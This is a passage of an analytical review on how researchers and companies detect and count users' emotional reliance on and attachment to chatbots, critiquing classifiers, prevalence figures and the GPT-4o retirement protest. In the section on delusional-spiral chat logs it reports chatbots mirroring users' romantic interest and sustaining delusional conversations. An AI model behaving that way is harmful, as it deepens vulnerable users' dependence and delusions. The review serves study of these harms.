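Phang and colleagues then compared activation rates with participants' initial scores. Participants who were lonelier at the start showed more emotional cues during the trial, and those with more social contact showed fewer. The researchers found no similar pattern for initial emotional dependence or problematic use. They present this result in charts, without correlations.

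This finding counts against using these classifiers to detect emotional overreliance. Someone who scores high may be turning to ChatGPT because they have few people to talk to. That fits the definition of affective use, and perhaps of emotional reliance, but it is little evidence of whether they could stop. Part of the link with loneliness also comes from how the classifiers are designed, since one detects expressions of loneliness and whether some of the others run depends on the loneliness gate.

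The study may have found no link with dependence largely because hardly any participants were dependent. A link is much harder to detect when nearly everyone scores near the bottom of the scale. Emotional dependence averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of 0.73. Problematic use averaged 1.20, with a standard deviation of 0.35, so at most 7% of participants can have scored 2.5 or higher on it, and the true share was probably much lower. Loneliness varied far more, with an average of 2.22 on a scale from 1 to 4, and roughly a third of participants would have scored above 2.5.

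The "initial" scores for dependence and problematic use also came from the end of the first week, because participants needed some experience with their assigned chatbot before they could answer. A week of short daily sessions is little time for dependence to develop, particularly for people who were using ChatGPT because a study paid them to. The result might differ among companion-app users who have talked to the same character for a year.

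The assigned topics are a weaker explanation. They must have added noise, because a third of participants were told to discuss personal matters whether or not they wanted to. But the same noise affected the comparison with loneliness, where the pattern was still visible.

The dependence questionnaire may also capture people who don't express emotion. Its five statements included "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot" and "Honestly, I always need the chatbot to be available". Someone who relies on ChatGPT at work could easily agree with the second. Fang and colleagues describe a "technology-dependent" pattern in which high dependence goes with long use, practical questions and little emotional content. If they are right, a search for affectionate wording would miss users who fit this pattern and might rank them among the least dependent.

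That pattern is still a hypothesis. Fang and colleagues combined separate associations to form it, and they point out that its elements need not occur in the same person. The finding that non-personal conversations were associated with more dependence among heavier users also comes from the kind of regression that seems to count participants several times.

Participants who used ChatGPT the most triggered more classifiers and also became more dependent, so classifier activations and dependence would probably rise together across the whole sample even if wording added no information beyond time spent. A fairer test would compare participants who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT and had the same dependence score after the first week. If those who used more emotional language in that week were more dependent by the fourth, their wording would have given an early warning that their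 hours of use could not.

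## How well can language models recognise reliant behaviour in a transcript?

Language models recognise reliant behaviour fairly well when it is explicit and common in the test data, and much worse when it is vague or rare. The best evidence comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who, unlike Phang and colleagues, published the precision and recall of their classifiers. Nguyen's team used conversations from Character.AI and Replika, where emotional reliance should be easier to find than on a general assistant.

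### Fourteen behaviours and 35 harms

Nguyen and colleagues compiled a Taxonomy of Relational Risks from earlier research. It lists 14 behaviours that may point to emotional overreliance and, separately, 35 harms, such as loneliness, loss of autonomy and divorce. Keeping the lists separate lets researchers study whether reliance is associated with harm instead of assuming that it is.

The table shows how often each behaviour appeared in the 114 transcripts the researchers analysed. A turn here is one message from the user, and it can show several behaviours.

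| Behaviour | Turns | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing details of one's private life | 608 | 35 |
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 457 | 58 |
| Trusting its personal advice | 201 | 22 |
| Depending on it for comfort or closeness | 178 | 16 |
| Letting it judge one's feelings or major decisions | 87 | 13 |
| Distress when it steps out of its expected role | 42 | 8 |
| Taking on its apparent emotions | 32 | 9 |
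| Fear or grief about losing it or seeing it change | 27 | 2 |
| Making it part of one's identity | 26 | 3 |
| Hurt or anger after a conflict with it | 24 | 6 |
| Calling it uniquely understanding or irreplaceable | 16 | 5 |
| Feeling less alone because of it | 7 | 4 |
| Feeling less need for other people | 5 | 5 |
| Returning compulsively after trying to stop | 1 | 1 |

The most common behaviours are weak evidence of overreliance. The researchers' example of sharing private life is "My parents have been fighting, and it's been really hard on me", which anyone might tell a chatbot once. The four behaviours that come closest to compulsive, exclusive or damaging to autonomy are letting the AI judge, calling it irreplaceable, needing other people less and returning compulsively. Together they make up 109 of the 1,711 labels, or 6%. Most of what the researchers counted is therefore better described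 as emotional reliance than as overreliance, and they agree that no single behaviour shows overreliance.

A harm counts only if it is linked to the AI. One man told Replika that his wife of 20 years had cheated on him, and Replika replied by asking his name. His distress at the reply counted as a harm, but his pain about the marriage did not.

The two lists overlap more than the researchers intended. The list of harms includes "dependency" and "attachment", which account for 24 of the 117 harm labels. Nguyen and colleagues report that depending on the AI for comfort often occurred alongside the harm of dependency, but these two labels partly describe the same thing.

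### Where the transcripts came from

The conversations came from an earlier project by Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), *How AI Companionship Develops*, which surveyed 303 adult users of AI companions. Of these, 167 agreed to donate their chats, but 37 supplied only screenshots. The other 130 supplied 155 transcripts. After removing role-play, Nguyen and colleagues had 114 transcripts from 110 people, with 12,726 user turns.

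Among the 63 donors whose files had usable timestamps, the median history covered only 0.1 days, or a couple of hours, though the mean was 92 days. A transcript that covers one evening can't show whether someone comes back every evening, so, unsurprisingly, compulsive return appeared only once.

Hwang and colleagues had also asked the donors about their attachment to their AI companion and the intensity of the relationship. Comparing those answers with the labelled behaviours would directly test criterion validity, but Nguyen and colleagues don't report that comparison. They compare the classifiers only with human readers, so their results can show whether a model recognises a behaviour, but not whether users who behave that way are attached or dependent.

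### How far did human readers agree?

Five of the researchers labelled the transcripts. Three to five of them read each transcript, at first independently, and they kept a label only if a majority supported it.

They measured their initial agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The median was 0.73 for the reliance behaviours and 0.78 for the harms. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised it, recommended requiring at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.80. Only two of the 14 behaviours exceeded 0.80, and compulsive return had the lowest value, at 0.53.

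These readers had also helped to write the definitions and had practised together on five transcripts, so outsiders would probably agree less often.

Nguyen and colleagues also give simple percentages of agreement, with a median of 74.3% for the reliance behaviours. Such percentages can mislead when a feature is rare. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026), two people labelled a sample of messages for whether the user praised the chatbot. They agreed on 98.2% of the messages, but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.13. For example, if two readers each mark 10 of 1,000 messages as praise and have only one of those messages in common, they disagree about 18 messages and agree about the other 982, or 98.2%. Almost all of that agreement is on messages that neither reader marked, and their kappa is 0.09.

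### A few users produced most of the reliant behaviour

At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 of the 114 transcripts (63.2%), but in only 9.8% of user turns. Nguyen and colleagues found harms in 12 transcripts (10.5%).

The 63.2% figure depends heavily on one broad behaviour, treating the AI as a genuine companion, which appeared in 58 of the 72 transcripts. It also depends on how long the transcripts are.

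The behaviour was very unevenly spread. Five transcripts contained 755 of the 1,243 labelled turns, or 60.7%, and two of them contained 43%. The median among the 72 was four labelled turns. Phang and colleagues found a similar concentration among heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. A study with 110 people may therefore include only a handful who show strong reliance, and their personal turns of phrase will strongly influence the results. For example, all 27 turns expressing fear or grief about losing the AI came from two transcripts. One of these users told the AI, "Sometimes I feel like you don't care if I come around anymore."

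The harms in the 12 transcripts also vary widely in seriousness. One user said they had nothing left to live for. Another had a brief, awkward chat with a character who wanted to be friends, and declined. "Negative emotions" was the most common harm label, with 37 of the 117. The 10.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how many users suffer lasting damage. It could be too high because it includes minor harms, or too low because users may never mention the worst effects to the AI.

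### What role-play does to a marker

Nguyen and colleagues removed 41 of the original 155 transcripts, about a quarter, because they were pure role-play. In role-play, users may speak as a character or narrate in the third person, so their words may not reflect their own feelings.

Removing these transcripts was reasonable, but it doesn't solve the problem, because many conversations mix fiction with real life. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which compared Character.AI users' survey answers with their donated chats, found romantic or intimate role-play in 68.0% of 4,664 chat sessions and users seeking emotional or social support in 80.3%. At least 48% of the sessions must therefore have contained both. Discarding every session with role-play would remove more than half of the sessions in which users sought support.

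Formatting can help to separate role-play from sincere statements. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, describes characters that invite users to write scenes with dialogue in quotation marks and narration in italics. A classifier could treat such text as fiction. But users can also role-play in plain first-person sentences, so a message like "I can't lose you" could be either fictional or sincere.

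People can express real feelings through obvious fiction, so a filter for role-play would remove some users who rely on AI emotionally. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) quotes Character.AI users on Reddit who use role-play as an emotional outlet. One bonds with parent-like characters and feels healthier for it. Another acts out situations that have triggered mental health episodes in the past, because nobody can get hurt in the chat. Both turn to an AI to manage their emotions, which is emotional reliance by definition.

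Role-play therefore causes false positives when researchers keep it and false negatives when they remove it. Some of it also seems to have passed the filter, which removed only transcripts that were entirely role-play. One of the 12 transcripts with harms centres on a fictional breakup with an "ex-partner". In the researchers' example of treating the AI as a genuine companion, the user asked to hear about its "life as a spy" and may well have been playing along. Their definition excludes role-play only if it is "clearly bounded".

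It would be better to label role-play as a separate feature and report each marker with and without it. For an individual user, the most informative remarks are probably those made outside the story, because the user is no longer speaking for a character. For example, someone might pause a romance to say that they dread the app closing.

### Testing the detectors

Nguyen and colleagues built a separate detector for each behaviour. They used three open models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, which they could run on their own machines without sending intimate conversations to an outside company. The model received a definition of the behaviour, rules for borderline cases, and the user's message with up to five messages on either side, then answered "yes" or "no". A company monitoring live chats would not have the later messages, so its detectors might do worse.

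The researchers tried each model with and without worked examples, and with and without step-by-step reasoning. They also combined the three models by majority vote, for a total of 24 configurations per behaviour. Worked examples helped with some behaviours and hurt with others, and reasoning made little difference on average.

They scored the detectors with F1, which combines precision *p* and recall *r* in one number:

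F1 = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A detector counted as satisfactory if its F1 was at least 0.70 for turns that showed the behaviour and averaged at least 0.80 across turns with and without it. One in five turns in these tests showed the behaviour, so a detector that flagged every turn would have had a precision of 20%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.33.

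Twelve of the 14 behaviours had at least one satisfactory detector. Models were best at recognising explicit statements, with F1 reaching 0.96 both for calling the AI irreplaceable and for fear or grief about losing it. Treating the AI as a genuine companion was the most widespread behaviour but had the lowest passing score, exactly 0.70, which only one of the 24 configurations reached. Affection and concern for an AI look much like ordinary friendliness, as earlier work on polite wording would suggest.

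These are the best scores out of 24 on the same data, so some are probably high by chance. It would be fairer to choose the configuration on one group of users and score it on another.

Several of the highest scores also come from very few people. The detector for feeling less alone had a perfect F1 of 1.00, but the behaviour appeared in only four transcripts. The detector's published recall values are all 0, 0.5 or 1, which suggests that the test included as few as two positive turns. Fear of loss appeared in two transcripts, and making the AI part of one's identity appeared in three. Nguyen and colleagues warn that these results are weak evidence of how the detectors would handle other users.

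No configuration detected any cases of the two rarest behaviours, needing other people less and returning compulsively. The test included only five examples of one and a single example of the other, too few to show much about whether models can recognise them. Unfortunately, both are among the behaviours closest to the definition of overreliance.

### From the test to real conversations

A test in which one turn in five is positive makes behaviours easier to compare, but it gives much higher precision than there would be in use. Depending on the AI for comfort appeared in 178 of 12,726 turns, or 1.4%. Nguyen and colleagues say that their precision figures do not apply at such low frequencies. They don't calculate what precision would be, but it can be roughly estimated from the published results.

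The best detector for this behaviour, a version of Gemma, had a precision of 0.793 and a recall of 0.775. With four negative turns for every positive one, its false-alarm rate *f* must have been

*f* = *r*(1 − *p*) / (4*p*) = 0.775 × 0.207 / (4 × 0.793) ≈ 0.051

In the full set of transcripts, the detector would find about 138 of the 178 true cases. It would also wrongly flag about 635 (5.1%) of the other 12,548 turns. Only 138 of its 773 flags would be right, so its precision would be 18% instead of 79%.

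The same calculation gives low figures for the other common behaviours whose detectors made some false alarms.

| Behaviour | Recall in test | Precision in test | Share of all turns | Estimated precision in all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing private life | 91% | 79% | 4.8% | 44% |
| Treating the AI as a companion | 79% | 63% | 3.6% | 20% |
| Trusting its personal advice | 94% | 89% | 1.6% | 33% |
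| Depending on it for comfort | 78% | 79% | 1.4% | 18% |

These estimates are probably too pessimistic, because the test had a higher share of easily confused turns than real conversation does. Half of its negative turns showed one of the other 13 behaviours, which are easy to mistake for the one being tested. In the full transcripts, such turns make up only about 8% of the negatives for dependence. If nine in ten of the detector's false alarms came from these turns, its precision in the full set would be about 39%. If all of them did, it would be 56%. The published results don't show how the false alarms were divided, so the true precision for dependence most likely lies between 18% and 56%.

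Perfect precision in the test doesn't guarantee high precision on the full set either. The best detector of users calling the AI irreplaceable made no false alarms, but judging from its recall values, the test had only about 12 positive turns and 48 negative ones. With so few negative turns, it would be hard to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, the detector would wrongly flag about 127 turns in the full set and find about 15 of the 16 real ones, for a precision of roughly 10%.

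Low precision per turn could be tolerable if a monitor looked for repeated signs. Transcripts in this dataset have 112 user turns on average. In a transcript of that length where the user never depended on the AI for comfort, the detector would still raise one to six false alarms, depending on where its errors fall, so a single flag would be very weak evidence. A high rate of flags over a long period would be better evidence, because the 16 transcripts that did show dependence showed it in 11 turns on average. Nguyen and colleagues also want any safety response to depend on recurring patterns. But a detector that misreads a user's habitual phrase will misread it every time, so repeated flags are not always independent evidence.

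### Attachment in the chats of people with delusions

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method on chat logs provided by 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot, or by their families. Many came through a support group. Delusions are fixed beliefs that people hold despite evidence against them. All the logs showed signs of delusional thinking, such as a belief that the user had discovered faster-than-light travel or had awakened a conscious AI.

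The logs contain 391,562 messages. Where the model is known, most are from conversations with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 codes, or features of a message. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored each message from 0 to 10 on how well it fitted each code, usually with a cutoff of seven. One participant accounted for 31% of all messages, so the researchers averaged the results across participants.

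| What the user expressed | Average share of user's messages | Users with at least five such messages |
|---|---|---|
| Friendship or partnership with the chatbot | 21.6% | 19 of 19 |
| Belief that it is a person or has feelings | 18.7% | 19 of 19 |
| Romantic interest in it | 5.8% | 15 of 19 |
| Loneliness or isolation | 1.6% | 16 of 19 |

All 19 expressed romantic interest at least once. But this code includes role-play between the user and the chatbot, which Nguyen and colleagues tried to exclude, so the two studies' figures are not comparable.

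Gemini's estimate that 21.6% of messages express friendship is probably much too high. When the researchers checked a small sample by hand, only five of the 12 messages that Gemini had flagged as expressing friendship actually did. One of the errors was a complaint in which the user wrote, "I don't know what to believe with you anymore." If five in 12 were typical, the true share would be about 9%, although 12 messages are far too few for a good estimate. Gemini did better on romantic interest, with nine of 12 right, and on isolation, with nine of ten. Human readers also agreed closely about isolation (a kappa of 0.93) but much less about romantic interest (0.40), so the definitions cause part of the difficulty.

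A model can still detect a rare kind of statement if the definition is strict. Suicidal thoughts appear in a tiny fraction of the logs, but when two of the researchers read all 81 messages that Gemini had flagged for them, they confirmed 69 (85%). The code required an explicit statement of present or future intent and a score of at least nine. For violent thoughts, with the same cutoff, they confirmed 82 of 133 (62%). A similarly strict definition might work for statements such as "I can't get through the day without you", but it would miss people who say the same thing less directly. The researchers read only flagged messages for this check, so we can't tell from it how many such people there are. Moore and colleagues recommend using their tool only for broad statistics or to select messages for human readers.

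Fiction and attachment can also overlap, as one case in the logs shows. A user spent a long time writing a screenplay with the chatbot, grew attached to a recurring character and had the chatbot play it. After it wrote love letters, the user developed romantic feelings for it. A classifier that had correctly labelled the early conversations as fiction would have needed to detect when that label became incomplete, even though the wording may have changed very little.

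After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at a similar point. The chatbot was also 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within three messages of the user doing so. That fits the evidence from companion apps that chatbots mirror users' emotions, but the comparison was with all 19 users' conversations. Some users had a romance with the chatbot and others hardly any, so part of the ratio reflects differences between users. The figures on length also don't show that romance kept people talking, because users who were already absorbed in a conversation may have been more likely to express romantic interest.

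The largest gap is the lack of a comparison group. Affectionate wording appeared in all 19 cases, but a search for it would also have found many other people, including users in OpenAI's study who strongly denied that ChatGPT was a friend. To learn whether attachment is more common before a delusional spiral, researchers would need to apply the same codes to equally heavy users who came to no harm.

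## How common are signs of attachment, and why do the counts differ?

Strong signs of attachment seem to be rare in ordinary chatbot use. For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and two other institutions had a language model rate about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The model found severe attachment in about 1 in 1,200 of them, according to Anthropic's summary. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1 in 670, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment.

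The rate of attachment reported for ChatGPT is almost twice the rate reported for Claude, but the two aren't directly comparable because the ChatGPT figure is a share of users and the Claude figure is a share of conversations. OpenAI also published a figure for messages, 0.03% or about 1 in 3,300, which is lower than the Claude figure. Which product appears to have more attachment therefore depends on which OpenAI figure is used.

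### Anthropic's four levels of attachment

The model that rated the Claude conversations followed a rubric, which is a set of written instructions with examples for each level.

| Level | What the user expresses | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | Thanks, or a single remark about feeling understood | About 99% |
| Mild | Looking forward to chats, or thinking of the AI as a friend | About 1 in 150 |
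| Moderate | Needing the AI in particular, or preferring it to people for emotional support | About 1 in 500 |
| Severe | Identity or self-worth that depends on the AI, sincere romantic love, or elaborate efforts to preserve its personality between chats | About 1 in 1,200 |

How common attachment appears to be depends on which levels of severity are counted. Severe cases alone make up 1 in 1,200 conversations. Including moderate cases raises the rate to about 1 in 350, and including mild ones raises it to roughly 1 in 100.

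The top level also differs from what psychologists usually mean by attachment. The rubric measures how closely a user's sense of self is tied to the AI. Someone who is fond of Claude and looks forward to talking to it, but has a secure sense of their own worth, would be a mild case. The figure of 1 in 1,200 is therefore closer to a rate of emotional overreliance than of attachment.

The model processed one conversation at a time, which made some of these distinctions hard to draw. In one of the rubric's examples of no attachment, the user says "I feel like you see me in a way nobody else does", but only once. A pattern of similar remarks would count as moderate. The model could detect patterns beyond the conversation only when users described their own habits, such as by writing "I keep coming back", so a user who came back every night without mentioning it would probably score lower than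 one who came back twice and apologised for it.

The same problem affects the rating for reliance and dependency, which was severe in about 1 in 2,500 conversations. The rubric includes instructions to consider what happens when the AI is unavailable. Most people have no reason to discuss that with a chatbot, so the rate is low partly because the subject seldom comes up.

Severe vulnerability was much more common, at about 1 in 300 conversations, but it describes the user's circumstances, such as a mental health crisis or complete isolation, rather than attachment. A person in crisis who turns to Claude once, and would have used any other chatbot just as readily, can be severely vulnerable without being attached. The researchers measured vulnerability because they thought it might make people easier to influence.

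Role-play may have inflated the attachment count, because the attachment rubric, unlike the reliance rubric, does not list an exclusion for role-play and fiction. In one group of severe cases, users had built romantic relationships with the AI, with names and anniversaries. Over half of them explicitly called the relationship real, but a large minority did not and may have been acting out a story. Across the moderate and severe cases, however, users treated the AI as a substitute for a therapist more often than as a romantic partner.

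### How Anthropic checked the ratings

To test the model's ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, including attachment. The model chose the same level as this person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Attachment was among the scales with the most exact matches.

The 96% figure counts any rating within one level as agreement, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A program that always answered "mild" would meet it for every case except the severe ones. The published rate of 1 in 1,200 depends on the line between moderate and severe, and a model could put many conversations on the wrong side of that line while staying within one level.

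Fifty conversations are also too few to show how often the main model wrongly gives a severe rating, since even a perfect score on them could not rule out an error rate of 6%. A smaller model first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. The main model rated about 1,250 of these, or 1.1%, as severe for attachment. If it wrongly gave that rating to only 0.6% of the conversations that didn't warrant it, about half of the severe cases would be mistakes.

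The researchers had good reason to include many severe cases in their test conversations, because a random sample of 50 would probably have contained none. But as a result, the test can't show how many of the severe ratings in ordinary traffic are correct. The researchers describe their results as a broad picture, not a precise measurement.

### What the other company figures count

An earlier study, Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), gives a much higher number because it counts a broader category. Of about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025, 2.9% were "affective", meaning that the user sought a personal exchange because of an emotional or psychological need. Most of these involved coaching or advice on relationships with other people. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

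Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) defines companionship by what the user wants from the conversation, such as friendship or relief from loneliness, and not by how attached the user is. Someone who writes to Claude on one lonely evening falls into this category but would probably be rated "none" for attachment. A deeply attached user who asks about a job application could be rated as attached but not counted under companionship. So the difference between just under 0.5% in April and 0.08% in December isn't evidence that attachment declined.

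The categories were also hard to apply. Three people labelled 100 conversations, and Claude's categories agreed with theirs 84.3% of the time. Anthropic reports that the labellers struggled too, because a single conversation about a bad week at work can include advice, coaching and counselling.

Product design also affects the results. Romantic and sexual role-play appeared in less than 0.1% of the Claude conversations, compared with 68% of the chat sessions that Character.AI users donated to researchers. Anthropic trains Claude to discourage such role-play, whereas Character.AI's characters include romantic partners. The low rate on Claude is therefore weak evidence of how people would behave with a chatbot designed to allow romance.

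OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% concerns a narrower group than Anthropic's 2.9%. It covers users who show potential signs of an exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. *Who's in Charge?* reports that more than 800 million people use ChatGPT each week, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million.

The 1.2 million figure could easily be far too high. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of such rare conversations. If its system wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 1,000, about 800,000 of the 1.2 million would be false positives. OpenAI did not publish the system's precision or recall for attachment. It reported that clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time, but they were judging ChatGPT's replies, not whether users were attached. OpenAI also warns that its estimates may change materially as its definitions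 and methods improve.

A 2026 figure is higher still, but it measures requests for advice. Anthropic sampled 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. According to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?*, around 6% of these involved requests for personal guidance, typically on questions such as whether to accept a job offer or leave a relationship. Health and careers accounted for 53% of the requests and relationships for only 12%. Many of these users presumably wanted information more than comfort, so the 6% doesn't show that the 2.9% from a year earlier has doubled.

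| Source and date of data | What it counts | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, spring 2026 | Requests for personal guidance | Conversations, filtered for unique users | About 6% |
| Anthropic, April 2025 | Affective use | Conversations | 2.9% |
| Anthropic, April 2025 | Companionship and role-play | Conversations | Under 0.5% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Potentially heightened attachment | Weekly users | 0.15% |
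| *Who's in Charge?*, December 2025 | Severe attachment | Conversations | 0.08% |
| *Who's in Charge?*, December 2025 | Severe reliance and dependency | Conversations | 0.04% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Potentially heightened attachment | Messages | 0.03% |

The table can't be used to rank products or show a trend, because almost any two rows differ in more than one way. The OpenAI and MIT study would add even higher numbers. Its classifier found affectionate language in 15% of conversations even among heavy users who strongly denied that ChatGPT was a friend.

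The best evidence of a trend comes from conversations that Claude users had marked with a thumbs up or down, which Anthropic keeps for longer than others. *Who's in Charge?* applied the same rubrics to over 500,000 of these. Combined, moderate and severe ratings for attachment, reliance, vulnerability and deference to the AI became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The definitions stayed constant, but the mix of users who give this feedback may have changed over the year, and users may have become more willing to talk about their troubles.

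### From conversations to people

Suppose a company examines 1.2 million conversations from 100,000 users and finds signs of severe attachment in 1,000 of the conversations. That is 1 in 1,200, the rate reported in *Who's in Charge?*. The share of users showing these signs would be 1% if each of the 1,000 conversations came from a different person, but only 0.01% if they all came from the same ten people.

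In general,

share of users flagged = *c* × *n* / *k*

where *c* is the share of conversations flagged, *n* is the average number of conversations per user, and *k* is the average number of flagged conversations per flagged user. *Who's in Charge?* gives *c* but neither *n* nor *k*, because the researchers analysed each conversation in isolation. The share of Claude users who are severely attached could be well above or well below 1 in 1,200.

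The two possibilities call for different responses. If a thousand people each say something alarming once, many may have been exaggerating or having a bad night. Ten people who say it 100 times each are much more likely to mean it.

OpenAI published rates for both users and messages, so the same formula can be used in reverse for a rough estimate, with messages in place of conversations. The message rate (0.03%) is a fifth of the user rate (0.15%), so *k* must be a fifth of *n*. If the average user sends 50 messages a week, a flagged user sends about ten that show signs of attachment. This assumes that OpenAI counted every user with at least one flagged message. If so, the signs came mostly from people who expressed attachment repeatedly, which fits the finding from ChatGPT's voice mode that a few users produce most of the emotional language.

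Anthropic checked whether a few people were responsible for the results in the April 2025 data. It reports that no type of affective conversation averaged more than 1.15 conversations per user in the sample. At that rate, 1,000 conversations would come from at least 870 people, so a handful of heavy users can't have produced the 2.9% figure.

A sample can contain few repeat users even if many people have companionship conversations repeatedly. If a company samples one conversation in 100, a user who has 100 companionship conversations will appear about once on average, so they can look the same in the sample as someone who had only one. But the first user has a 63% chance of appearing at least once, compared with 1% for the second. A random sample of conversations therefore gives a fair picture of conversations but exaggerates how many people have companionship conversations.

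Keeping one conversation per person, as a filter for unique users does, stops anyone from being counted twice, but heavy users are still more likely to enter the sample. The filter also causes undercounting. If a tenth of someone's conversations are about personal troubles, there is a 90% chance that the one kept is about something else. To find out how many people are attached, a company would have to sample users first and then examine all of their conversations over a fixed period.

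### Three counts of the same Character.AI users

Even when researchers count people, the result depends on what they examine. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured companionship in three ways among 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. Their study is titled *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* and also appeared as *The Rise of AI Companions*.

| Evidence | Who counts as a companionship user | Share |
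|---|---|---|
| Main purpose, chosen from four options | Those who chose companionship | 11.8% of 1,131 |
| Relationship with their most-used chatbot, in their own words | Those who used terms such as "friend" or "partner" | 51.0% of 1,131 |
| 4,664 donated chat sessions | Those with at least one companionship session | 92.9% of 237 |

In the middle row, the same people gave both survey answers. Among those who chose a main purpose other than companionship, 46.8% still described their chatbot in terms of companionship. Someone can, for example, use Character.AI mainly for fun and also think of a character as a friend.

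The two answers also differ in the other direction. From the published percentages, about 18% of those who said companionship was their main purpose did not describe their chatbot with a relationship title, so a researcher who relied on those titles would miss them.

Labelling errors are unlikely to explain much of the gap between the three measures. Human readers agreed with the model's labels 92% of the time for the descriptions and 93% for the chats. The share among donors is high mostly because a single session was enough for a donor to be counted. Donors averaged roughly 20 sessions each. If every session had only a 12% chance of involving companionship, about 92% of people with 20 sessions would have at least one that did. Donors also chose which conversations to share.

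All three measures were associated with lower well-being, even after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for how intensively people used the chatbots and, for the chats, for who had agreed to donate them. This suggests that each measure captures something important, although unhappy people may be more likely to seek companionship in the first place. For the chats, the researchers used the share of each person's sessions that involved companionship. This distinguishes people better than whether they had any such sessions, because 93% of them did.

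### Does confiding in a chatbot count?

The most common theme in the donated sessions was emotional and social support, which included talking about personal challenges and health. Zhang and colleagues treat this as companionship. Under Anthropic's attachment rubric, by contrast, the model must disregard the topic and judge the user's stance towards the AI. Sharing information, however personal, doesn't count as attachment unless the user also expresses a bond with the AI or emotional dependence on its replies.

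Other researchers do count disclosure. One of the six items in the relational half of the LLM-D12 questionnaire is about sharing details of one's private life. Nguyen and colleagues' Taxonomy of Relational Risks also includes such sharing. It accounted for 608 of their 1,711 labels, so leaving it out would have lowered their count by over a third.

Suppose a user writes, "I was diagnosed with epilepsy last month and I haven't told my wife. How do I bring it up?" Under the taxonomy, this is a reliant behaviour. Anthropic's 2025 study would probably count it as affective use, because the user wants advice about a relationship. Under the attachment rubric, it scores nothing, because the user expresses no feelings about Claude.

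Disclosure can reasonably be counted as a sign of attachment, because people become close largely by confiding in each other. Someone who takes every private trouble to a chatbot is using it as a safe haven, one of the functions of an attachment figure. Anthropic's rule would miss such a person if they never commented on the relationship. But people also have to reveal private facts to get useful advice. The man with epilepsy can't get help with telling his wife unless he mentions the epilepsy, just as he would have to mention it to a pharmacist.

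Much of the dispute comes from treating attachment and emotional reliance as the same thing. Anthropic's rule of not counting disclosure is better for attachment, because a bond with a particular figure should show in what a person says about that figure. But confiding in an AI for comfort is direct evidence of emotional reliance, which means turning to an AI for support. Anthropic's rubric for reliance and dependency also excludes disclosure, because it covers being unable to cope without the AI. So neither its attachment rate nor its reliance and dependency rate measures how many people rely on Claude for comfort. The 2.9% rate for affective use comes closer, though it also counts one-off use.

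The Character.AI survey provides some evidence that people who are more willing to confide in chatbots have lower well-being if they use them mainly for companionship, but slightly higher well-being if their main purpose is something else. If this is right, disclosure is of little concern by itself and is informative only when considered with the kind of relationship a user has with the chatbot. The evidence is thin, however, because the difference between the two groups was smaller and not statistically significant when Zhang and colleagues identified companionship users from the users' own descriptions instead.

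People's disclosures were often more about their troubles than about the chatbot. Emotional distress appeared in 60.8% of high-disclosure conversations, and suicidal thoughts in 18.0%. These would count as vulnerability under Anthropic's rubrics.

It would be more useful to know whether the user confides in anyone else. Users sometimes mention this. In *Who's in Charge?*, one group of conversations with moderate attachment included remarks such as "I can't tell any real person this". Such a remark is much better evidence of exclusive reliance than a detailed account of an illness, though it reveals little about the user's private life.

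## What do people's reactions to losing an assistant show about attachment?

Distress at separation is part of the definition of attachment, so users' reactions to losing an AI are one way to test whether they are attached to it. This test doesn't depend on how affectionate their everyday messages to the AI are. It also avoids a weakness of questionnaires, which mostly ask people to guess how upset they would be. Companies have provided several such tests by changing or withdrawing popular chatbots, and one research team has paid people to stop using AI. However, most studies of these losses still rely on users' wording, taken from public posts about the AI instead of private messages to it.

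### The protest over GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, until then ChatGPT's default model, for most users. Many protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI brought the old model back within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

These users lost a particular model but could still use ChatGPT, so their grief is better evidence of a bond with a character than anger during an outage would be. The same is true of the distress at a change of personality in OpenAI's survey.

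*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025, which two people read and labelled with ten codes. About 27% of the posts expressed relational attachment and 13% practical dependence, including 6% that expressed both. One user wrote of a character they had named, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

The split is less clear than it looks from these figures. The practical group seems to consist of three codes. The largest, with 143 posts, is for feeling valued, respected or understood. Only 55 posts were about productivity and one was about relying on the model for decisions, so practical dependence in the ordinary sense appeared in about 4% of posts.

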